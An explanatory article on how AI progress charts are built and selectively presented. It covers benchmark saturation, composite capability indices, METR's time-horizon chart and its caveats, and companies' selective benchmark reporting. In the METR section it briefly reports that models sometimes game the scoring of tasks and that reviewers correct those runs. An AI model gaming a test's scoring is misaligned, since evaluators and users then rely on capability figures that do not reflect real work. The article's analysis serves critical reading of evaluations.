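# How AI progress charts are selected to support a story, and how to check them

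## What a progress chart is made of, and when selection misleads

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. A progress chart uses such results to show how AI ability changes with time, cost or computing power. In the most common form, each dot is a model, plotted by release date on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, and a line runs through the dots.

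People use AI progress charts to argue that progress is speeding up, that it has stalled, that AI deserves investment or that governments should regulate it. All of these arguments can rest on accurate numbers, because the person making the chart chooses which numbers to include and how to show them. Every chart involves some selection, so readers need a way to tell when it misleads.

### Scores, saturation and composite indices

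A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI history. Early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, so the score separates models only in between. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, if the top models all score 40%, they have not solved the task, and a new technique may still separate their scores.

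To see how common this is, they took 60 text benchmarks and divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical noise in that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The index was 0.7 or higher, which they class as high or very high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated, because the index doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling.

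The count also depends on how the index treats the number of questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model gets 95% of 400 questions right and the fifth-best gets 93%. If the test is treated as having 20 questions, its index is 0.93, which is "very high". If all 400 are counted, the index is 0.24, which is "low". They found that the ranking of the benchmarks changed little between these two settings (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore much more robust to this choice than the figure of 29.

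Saturation can be good news, because if the test was sound, the models have learned to do the task. But a chart of saturated scores is misleading when someone presents its flat end as a slowdown in AI. If a model scores 97%, its successor can score at most three points higher, however much better it is.

A composite index gets around this by estimating one number from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

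score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how steeply scores rise with capability around that point. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with each. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula would give them scores of about 23% and 88%.

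The drawback is that the formula assumes a single number can describe a model, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Epoch AI, the research group where most of this work took place, now publishes a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores still depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the group recalculates the index from mathematics or software benchmarks alone, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch scales these narrower versions to rise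 at the same overall pace as the general index, so a chart of them is not evidence that mathematics and programming are improving equally fast.

### The choices behind a chart

An index is one decision among many. The table lists them roughly in the order in which a reader can check them.

| Choice | What the maker decides | How another decision can change the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the chart should establish | "AI is improving" needs less evidence than "AI is improving faster than before" |
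| Measure | The quantity on the vertical axis, such as percentage correct, length of task or an index | A rise from 96% to 98% is two points, or half of all remaining errors |
| Benchmarks | Which tests supply the numbers | A saturated test gives a flat line where a new, harder one gives a steep line |
| Systems | Which models appear, and whose | A company's model may lead a chart only because a rival's is missing |
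| Test conditions | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing power per answer | If only the newer model had tools, part of its gain belongs to the tools |
| Period | The first and last dates | A start just before a big jump raises the average pace |
| Scale | Where the axis begins, and whether equal distances mean equal differences (linear) or equal ratios (log) | Steady doubling is a straight line on a log scale and an ever steeper curve on a linear one |
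| Fitted curve | The shape of the trend line and how far it extends past the data | The same dots may fit both continued growth and a levelling off |
| Comparison line | A human baseline, a rival's score or some other yardstick | A model can be above the average adult and below the expert |
| Caption | The title, the labels and the surrounding text | "Best model on this test" can become "AI overtakes programmers" |

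Test conditions are especially hard to check from the chart alone. Epoch AI found that results depend heavily on how testers set up the benchmark and access the model, and that many of these details rarely become public, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

### Who publishes progress charts

When AI companies announce a new model, they publish benchmark results to show that it beats its predecessor and its rivals. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 2025. They describe the benchmarks in these announcements as "flexible narrative devices" and as a curated subset, probably narrower than what the companies test in-house. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to be selective, because the announcements promote a product.

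Investors want to know whether money spent on AI will pay off, and those who have already spent it have some reason to hope it will. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay from a venture capital firm, calls the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". The curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from April 2026, describes optimists who cite the curve as a sign that machines will soon do most skilled work and safety campaigners who cite it as a warning of catastrophe. Forecasters want a trend regular enough to extend, and Ho and colleagues projected theirs three years ahead.

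Sceptics look for evidence that AI's results fall short of the excitement, and METR has supplied some of that too. In a trial it published in 2025, software developers who used AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. Sceptics took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated that the tools probably made developers about 20% faster. METR's researchers told the newspaper that they are not rooting for either outcome, and other people can select evidence without acting in bad faith. A person who already thinks AI is accelerating will find the steep chart more informative than the flat one, and will probably stop looking sooner after finding it.

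### When selection becomes cherry-picking

Ordinary selection becomes cherry-picking when a reasonable alternative choice would have changed the chart's message and its maker doesn't tell the reader so.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark, measured every six months from January 2024, was 40, 44, 60, 62, 64 and 66. One chart covers January 2024 to January 2025 and is titled "20 points in a year". Another covers July 2025 to July 2026 and is titled "Only 4 points in a year". Both are accurate. But if someone presents either chart as showing how fast AI generally improves, the other year would also be a reasonable choice, and it would reverse the message.

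*On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) answers the first question with a measure called support, which is the share of all valid pairs of start and end points for which a statement about a trend holds. In the imaginary series, four pairs of dates lie exactly a year apart, with gains of 20, 18, 4 and 4 points. The statement "scores rise by at least 10 points a year" holds for two of the four, so its support is one half. Low support means that the trend holds for the chosen dates but fails for most others.

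Asudeh and colleagues take their real example from a 2007 presidential debate, in which Rudy Giuliani claimed that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. The figure compares 1996–2001 with 1990–1995, although Giuliani took office in 1994. By the paper's approximate yearly counts, adoptions peaked at 4,000 in 1997 and fell to 2,700 by 2001, a quarter below their 1996 level.

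The method covers only trends drawn between two points, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which alternatives are valid. That often depends on what the chart claims. If the second imaginary chart were titled "Progress in the past year", the jump of late 2024 would fall outside the claim and the chart would be fair. Asudeh and colleagues count a trend as cherry-picked whether its author chose the points on purpose or by accident, since it misleads readers either way. Their measure does not cover disclosure, the subject of the second question, but disclosure matters. If a maker shows one favourable benchmark and adds that three similar ones show no gain, readers know enough to discount the favourable result.

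Three other things are easy to confuse with cherry-picking.

- A drawing error is a mismatch between the picture and its own numbers, as in the charts at OpenAI's launch of GPT-5, where some bars had the wrong height. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), which sorts misleading charts into types, puts such mismatches under visual encoding and cherry-picking under manipulated data. A reader can catch a drawing error by comparing the bars with their labels, which is no help against cherry-picking.
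- False data means that the numbers themselves are wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic people shared a figure that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The study behind it was later retracted over doubts about its data.
- Legitimate selection leaves out what would not change the message. A chart that compares OpenAI's o1 and o3 models can omit WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, because both would probably score near the top and the result would say nothing about which is better.

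### Misleading charts in public debate

Evidence on how often each of these problems occurs comes from outside AI. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) studied charts about COVID-19 on Twitter. The researchers collected 2.2 billion posts from between May 2020 and September 2021, narrowed them to original English-language posts with images, and drew a random sample of about 163 million. Two machine-learning filters, one for text and one for images, picked out 80,400 posts that probably contained a chart. The researchers checked a random 33,808 of these by hand and kept 9,958.

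One author developed a list of codes from 400 posts, two authors tested and refined it on 200, and the first author then applied it to the whole set. The codes recorded where the chart came from, what the post argued, whether the chart broke common design rules (such as by cutting off an axis or using two different vertical axes) and whether the argument contained a reasoning error. A post counted as cherry-picking if its conclusion fitted the evidence shown but would probably not hold up against more representative evidence. One such post compared the case curve for summer 2020 with the higher one for summer 2021 to suggest that vaccination had failed, but left out the steep fall in cases in early 2021.

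Most of the posts (8,419) shared figures without making an argument. Of the 1,539 that did make one, 1,291, or 84%, contained at least one reasoning error. *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), the Visualization Design Lab's plain-language summary, uses the 84% figure. As a share of all the charts in the study, it is 13%.

Among the posts that argued a point, 45% inferred a cause from the chart, 37% cherry-picked and 29% judged the figures against an arbitrary threshold. Only ten posts misread the chart itself. Posts with reasoning errors broke a design rule about as often as posts without them (11% and 13%). Cherry-picking appeared on both sides, in 28% of the posts that supported measures such as masks and vaccines and in 40% of those that opposed them.

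In 58% of the posts that argued a point, the chart was a screenshot from a reputable source, such as a government or a news outlet. The person who posted it added the argument and often chose the data too, since many of the screenshots came from dashboards where users choose which countries to plot. Lisnic and colleagues call such charts "vulnerable" because they are accurate and made with no clear intent to mislead, but lack the context that would prevent a biased reading.

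An earlier survey gave nearly the opposite result. Lisnic and colleagues write that the survey, by Lo and colleagues, gathered 1,143 charts that people had already labelled as misleading. They count 57% of those as having problems of design or perception, and only 7% as faithful plots with a misleading message. Part of the difference must come from the sampling, since people like to complain about ugly charts and a collection of complaints will contain a lot of them.

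The Twitter figures also have limits. They cover one subject on one platform, record what posters wrote and not what readers came to believe, and rest largely on one person's coding. The researchers had first tried rating charts for deceptiveness. Four people scored the same 400 posts, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and results below 0.667 are usually discarded. The raters noticed different features of the charts, and their views on the pandemic influenced their scores. People with strong views about AI would probably do no better at judging whether a progress chart looks deceptive, but they can check whether a different start date or benchmark reverses its message.

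## Checking what the chart measures: the METR time-horizon chart

Optimists and safety campaigners both cite METR's time-horizon chart, but people often take the hours on its vertical axis to mean something METR didn't measure. Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that when a metric becomes a meme, "it gains in popularity what it loses in ...". For each model, METR estimates the length of software task at which the model would succeed half the time, and it measures length by how long the task takes skilled people.

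### From tasks to a number of hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number to 228. The updated suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 mostly longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five machine-learning research problems. Each task is self-contained, and a program can mark the result as a pass or a fail.

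METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Failed attempts don't count, so the result leaves out how often people fail. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

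Next, the model attempts each task, usually six to eight times. It works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its successive steps. Reviewers check runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring and correct the results.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that composite indices use, to the relation between task length and success. An analysis that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula as

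p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are numbers that differ from model to model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

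Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. By the formula, the odds are (h/t)^β, so h^β = 4 and (h/16)^β = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 16, so β is 1 and h is four hours. The model has a four-hour time horizon even though nobody has given it a four-hour task. METR's real fits use many more tasks, but the horizon is still a point on a fitted curve, not the length of any task the model completed.

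### What the success threshold does

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% becomes h(1/4)^(1/β). For the imaginary model, the 80% horizon is one hour. One person could therefore call it a four-hour model and another a one-hour model from the same data.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart on 20 February 2026 with estimates of about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.52. With that slope, the formula predicts success on 58% of eight-hour tasks and 94% of five-minute tasks, so a headline saying the model nearly always succeeds would have to be about tasks that take minutes.

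Extending the formula to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number is too unreliable to quote. In notes for METR nine months after the original paper came out, one of its main authors explained that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

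A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user can't run the model twice on the same task and expect one success.

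The choice of success threshold affects claims about what a model can do today much more than claims about how fast horizons grow. METR finds very similar growth trends at 50% and 80%, but a model's horizon at 80% may be a tenth as long as at 50%, or even shorter.

### How firm the hours are

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 98 hours. METR calculates such an interval by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts many times, refitting the curve each time, and keeping the middle 95% of the estimates. No task in the suite takes people more than 30 hours, so the top of this interval was far beyond the longest task.

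On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

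In its March analysis, METR also tried other reasonable ways of handling the data. The table shows roughly how each one changes Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Where METR gives only a percentage for recent models, the table applies it to 12 hours.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
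| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Curves of other shapes | down to about 8 hours |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |

If METR counts every task under 15 minutes as a pass, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to nine, even though the change can only improve the model's record. This happens because Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and only a shallow curve can allow for such failures. Without them, the curve is steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length and 80% at a longer one (over two hours, almost double the earlier figure).

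METR's analyst thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than these modelling choices, and outside critics have made a similar point. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range of the best models of 2025, so each task is 7% of the group. Because the tasks' topics are public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also shows how a few results can shift the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it passed none of the tasks between two and four hours.

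Recalculating the horizons using only the private tasks is a partial test for gaming. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and without them most models' 50% horizons change by only 5 to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, and almost all of that drop, which amounts to several hours, comes from the five machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The test can't rule out training on the topics of the private tasks, but it gives little sign that companies have widely trained on the public ones.

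The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR estimated the lengths of the other 26, and it found that about a fifth of its estimates are off by more than a factor of four. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are also the most likely to be overestimated, which pushes up the horizons of the strongest models.

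By then, few tasks in METR's suite were too hard for the best models. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on the chart saying "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A horizon of 20 or 40 hours quoted from that version of the chart is therefore one that METR considers unreliable.

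METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* that it needed much longer tasks, and in November it released a new suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing an article in The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new suite can measure longer time horizons, but most of its human times are estimates, so the longest horizons depend even more on how long researchers think a task would take.

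### How the caveats disappear

METR has published answers to three common misreadings.

- A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for 12 hours. The hours are human hours, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Splitting work into pieces doesn't lengthen it either: METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks done a thousand times.
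- An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and they suit someone with no background in the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. In other fields the level can be very different. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.
- A horizon of X hours doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every task shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

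The 50% threshold is often the first detail that summaries omit. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* defined it correctly in the article but left it out of the headline. Even specialists make this mistake, as on Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, where the summary describes the figure as the "longest task that the model can complete" before the page explains the method correctly. But Opus 4.6 sometimes completed tasks longer than its horizon and failed others that take people minutes.

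The same thing happened with the November update. Faisal's headline keeps one important caveat, that AI "still fails the judgment test", but neither the headline nor the article gives a success rate for the week-long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's report, doesn't give one either. Both articles also say that the original chart showed task length doubling every four months. METR's figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four is closer to its later estimates for recent years.

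On social media, the claim can stray even further from what the chart measures. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus quotes a prediction that within a year AI would do "a reasonable job on most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". METR's data didn't support going from software to all mental work, from a 50% success rate to a reasonable job on most tasks, or from tidy problems to the messiest ones.

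Sequoia Capital called this the exponential curve to bet on and extended it years ahead. As an investor, it needs to know whether customers will pay for an AI agent. Customers pay for work that is right often enough to be worth checking, in offices where much of the knowledge needed is unwritten. The chart measures performance on test tasks, so investors need separate evidence that progress on those tasks leads to work customers will pay for.

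### Do the tasks resemble real work?

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong result. Kwa and colleagues had scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test, and compared the messier half with the cleaner half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin sees a strong case for treating this as the main finding, because METR itself considers these tasks closer to real software work. He argues that the benchmark would not have had the same impact if METR had publicised this result instead.

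Witkin is right that the messier tasks are better evidence of how a model would do in a job. But the 30% limit applied to the models in the original paper. The best of those had a time horizon of about an hour, and the messier half included tasks much longer than that. The limit also describes only how able models were in early 2025. It doesn't show that they were improving more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones, and the rate of improvement was the main thing Kwa and colleagues set out to measure.

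Later evidence has mostly supported Witkin about the level. METR later found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs its checks. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. Models had improved somewhat on that task, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rated "borderline above the bar" when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the top two on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

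Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform on tasks inside the companies. Naam derived 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

The comparison is rough. METR had not measured those models on its old suite, so Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. Employees may also give a model tasks that nobody could complete, which a benchmark would never include. Naam's essay discusses both problems. Even if the ratios were ten times too high, the horizons inside the companies would still be three to four times shorter than the chart suggests. Someone who wants to know how much work AI can take over should start from data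 like these.

### What survives the objections

METR has published a longer list of limitations than most of its critics have. According to the notes quoted above, time horizons are imprecise and vary between fields by orders of magnitude, and the suite may favour models because researchers tend to build tasks that AI can nearly do. Companies also train their models on problems that can be graded automatically, as every METR task can. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the notes' author says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

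The author still defends the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. The slope can be reliable even when the individual points aren't. If GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and Opus 4.5 had one of five hours in late 2025, horizons grew 9,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. If the five hours should be two and a half, there were 12 doublings, and the doubling time is only 8% longer. The same error would make a comparison between neighbouring models unreliable. The estimates rise from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 1.2 doublings, so halving the later figure leaves almost no progress.

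A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* agreed that the measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argued that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. METR's own work on other fields found such trends, at different levels. The other data matter because six years of results from one task suite could all share the same bias.

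*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) reached much the same conclusion after allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. That would make the longest tasks look too short and could also make the doubling time wrong.

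The trend is less certain over short periods. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Equal ratios of human time also don't always mean equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold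 increases and look the same on METR's log scale. Models that are improving at a steady pace can appear to accelerate as their horizons pass through the easier range.

The meaning of the hours also becomes less clear as horizons lengthen. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. According to METR's notes, there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves working back and forth with a person.

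## Checking which benchmarks were chosen

METR's chart rests on one suite of tasks, so people who argue about it are at least arguing about the same numbers. But a company announcing a model can choose from hundreds of benchmarks, and it doesn't have to use the ones its rivals used or the ones it used last time.

### What companies highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues chose 11 leading developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China. They read the main announcement for each of the developers' 139 model releases in 2025 and wrote down every benchmark it mentioned. Twenty-seven announcements mentioned none, and the other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total.

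Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release, although benchmarks introduced in December had little time to be reused before the year ended. The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of questions from an American mathematics competition for school students. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular benchmark appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

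Some of this variety is legitimate, because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, and competition mathematics is not a relevant test for an image generator. The announcements also overlap, since 74.5% of them included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, such as GPQA Diamond. Readers can therefore often compare two new models on at least one test, but it may not be the one that the company's argument depends on.

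New benchmarks make it harder to compare a new model with old ones, because they have no earlier scores unless someone goes back and tests the older models. Baack and colleagues found that 28.1% of the highlighted benchmarks were published in 2025. The true share is slightly lower, because the study counts SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, although OpenAI released it in August 2024. Developers also highlighted their own models' results on 36 benchmarks they had wholly or partly created, ten of them from OpenAI. A company may write a test because no good one exists, but it also knows better than anyone what its models do well and could design the test to favor them.

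The same benchmark can also appear under different labels. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Charts headed "Reasoning" and "Coding" may therefore plot the same scores. Benchmarks with broad labels can also have narrow content. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

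Humanity's Last Exam is also the study's main example of a benchmark that stayed popular despite criticism. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity.

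The developers had some excuse. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam's questions, so if the 29% figure held across all three subjects, roughly 5% of the exam would be affected. That matters a great deal for a chart of chemistry scores or for models close to the maximum, but much less for a model that gets most of the exam wrong.

### What the counts can't show

All these figures describe results that companies chose to highlight. Baack and colleagues had no access to the results that companies left out, so they can't say how often a company omitted a score because it disliked the result. A benchmark may also be missing from an announcement because the company never ran it, because its models had already saturated it, or because the result is in the model card, a longer technical document that often accompanies a release and that the study excluded.

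It also covers only one year, so it can't show whether companies are becoming more selective. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the decisions. The counts establish that companies have a great deal of freedom to choose benchmarks, but not that they use it to hide bad results.

### How much choosing the best result can add

The damage this freedom could do is easier to estimate. Suppose a new model is five points better than its predecessor on each of several equally good benchmarks, none of which measures the gain exactly. On a test with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, the score of a model that averages 80% has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 2.8 points from chance. For the difference between two such models, the standard deviation is about four points, or less if they tend to miss the same questions.

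Suppose measured gains vary around a true gain of five points, with a standard deviation of three. A company that runs one benchmark will report five points on average. If it runs ten and publishes only the largest gain, it will report 9.6 on average, because the largest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero.

| Benchmarks run | Average error of the best result, in standard deviations | Reported gain, independent errors | Reported gain, errors correlated at 0.5 |
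|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6 points | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.6 points | 9.0 points |

A sceptic can do the reverse and report the smallest of the ten measured gains, which will average 0.4 points. One person can therefore report that the model improved by almost ten points and another that it barely improved, both using real results. Showing several benchmarks only partly fixes this if they are still the most favourable ones. The best three of ten would show an average gain of 8.2 points.

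The last column of the table allows for benchmarks that tend to err in the same direction. If σ is the standard deviation of each error and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the best result is too high on average by

E × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where E is the number in the table's second column. The square root appears because each error has a part that all the benchmarks share and a part of its own, and choosing between benchmarks can exploit only the second part. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten exaggerates the gain by about two points instead of nearly five.

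But picking a benchmark at random doesn't remove the part of the error that all of them share. If the new model's training data happened to resemble all ten benchmarks, all ten would overstate the gain.

Some differences between benchmarks also reflect real differences in ability, not luck. Claude models are better at programming than their general level predicts, as the composite index showed. If a company highlights its model's strongest subject, repeating the test will give a similar result. The company exaggerates when it presents progress in that subject as progress in AI generally. The same arithmetic applies if "error" means the distance from the model's average improvement.

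Readers could correct for the effect of selection if companies said how many benchmarks they had run. Companies usually highlight only a subset, so readers have to guess the total.

Combining many benchmarks leaves less room for choice. Ho and colleagues recalculated their index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. With every benchmark included, the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year. The median of the 100 recalculations was 0.54, and 95% fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Someone who tried 20 such selections and published the fastest result would report about 0.64, a sixth more than the full set gives. Picking benchmarks deliberately could exaggerate progress more, but a sixth is far less than the near-doubling in the ten-benchmark example.

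### Do models look better on the benchmarks companies report?

Ho and colleagues also tested for selective reporting directly. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever published a result on it. This group included GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, but not GeoBench or SimpleBench, which asks trick questions that ordinary people answer well. If developers favour benchmarks that suit their models, or train their models to do well on them, models should look more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks than on the others.

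The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with ten unreported ones. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The two groups had to share a benchmark to put the estimates on the same scale, so the researchers repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks.

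On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported group, which is about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The researchers then shuffled the benchmarks into random groups many times. A gap that large appeared by chance in 10% to 37% of the shuffles, depending on the shared benchmark, with an average of 22%. By the usual standard of 5%, the difference isn't statistically significant.

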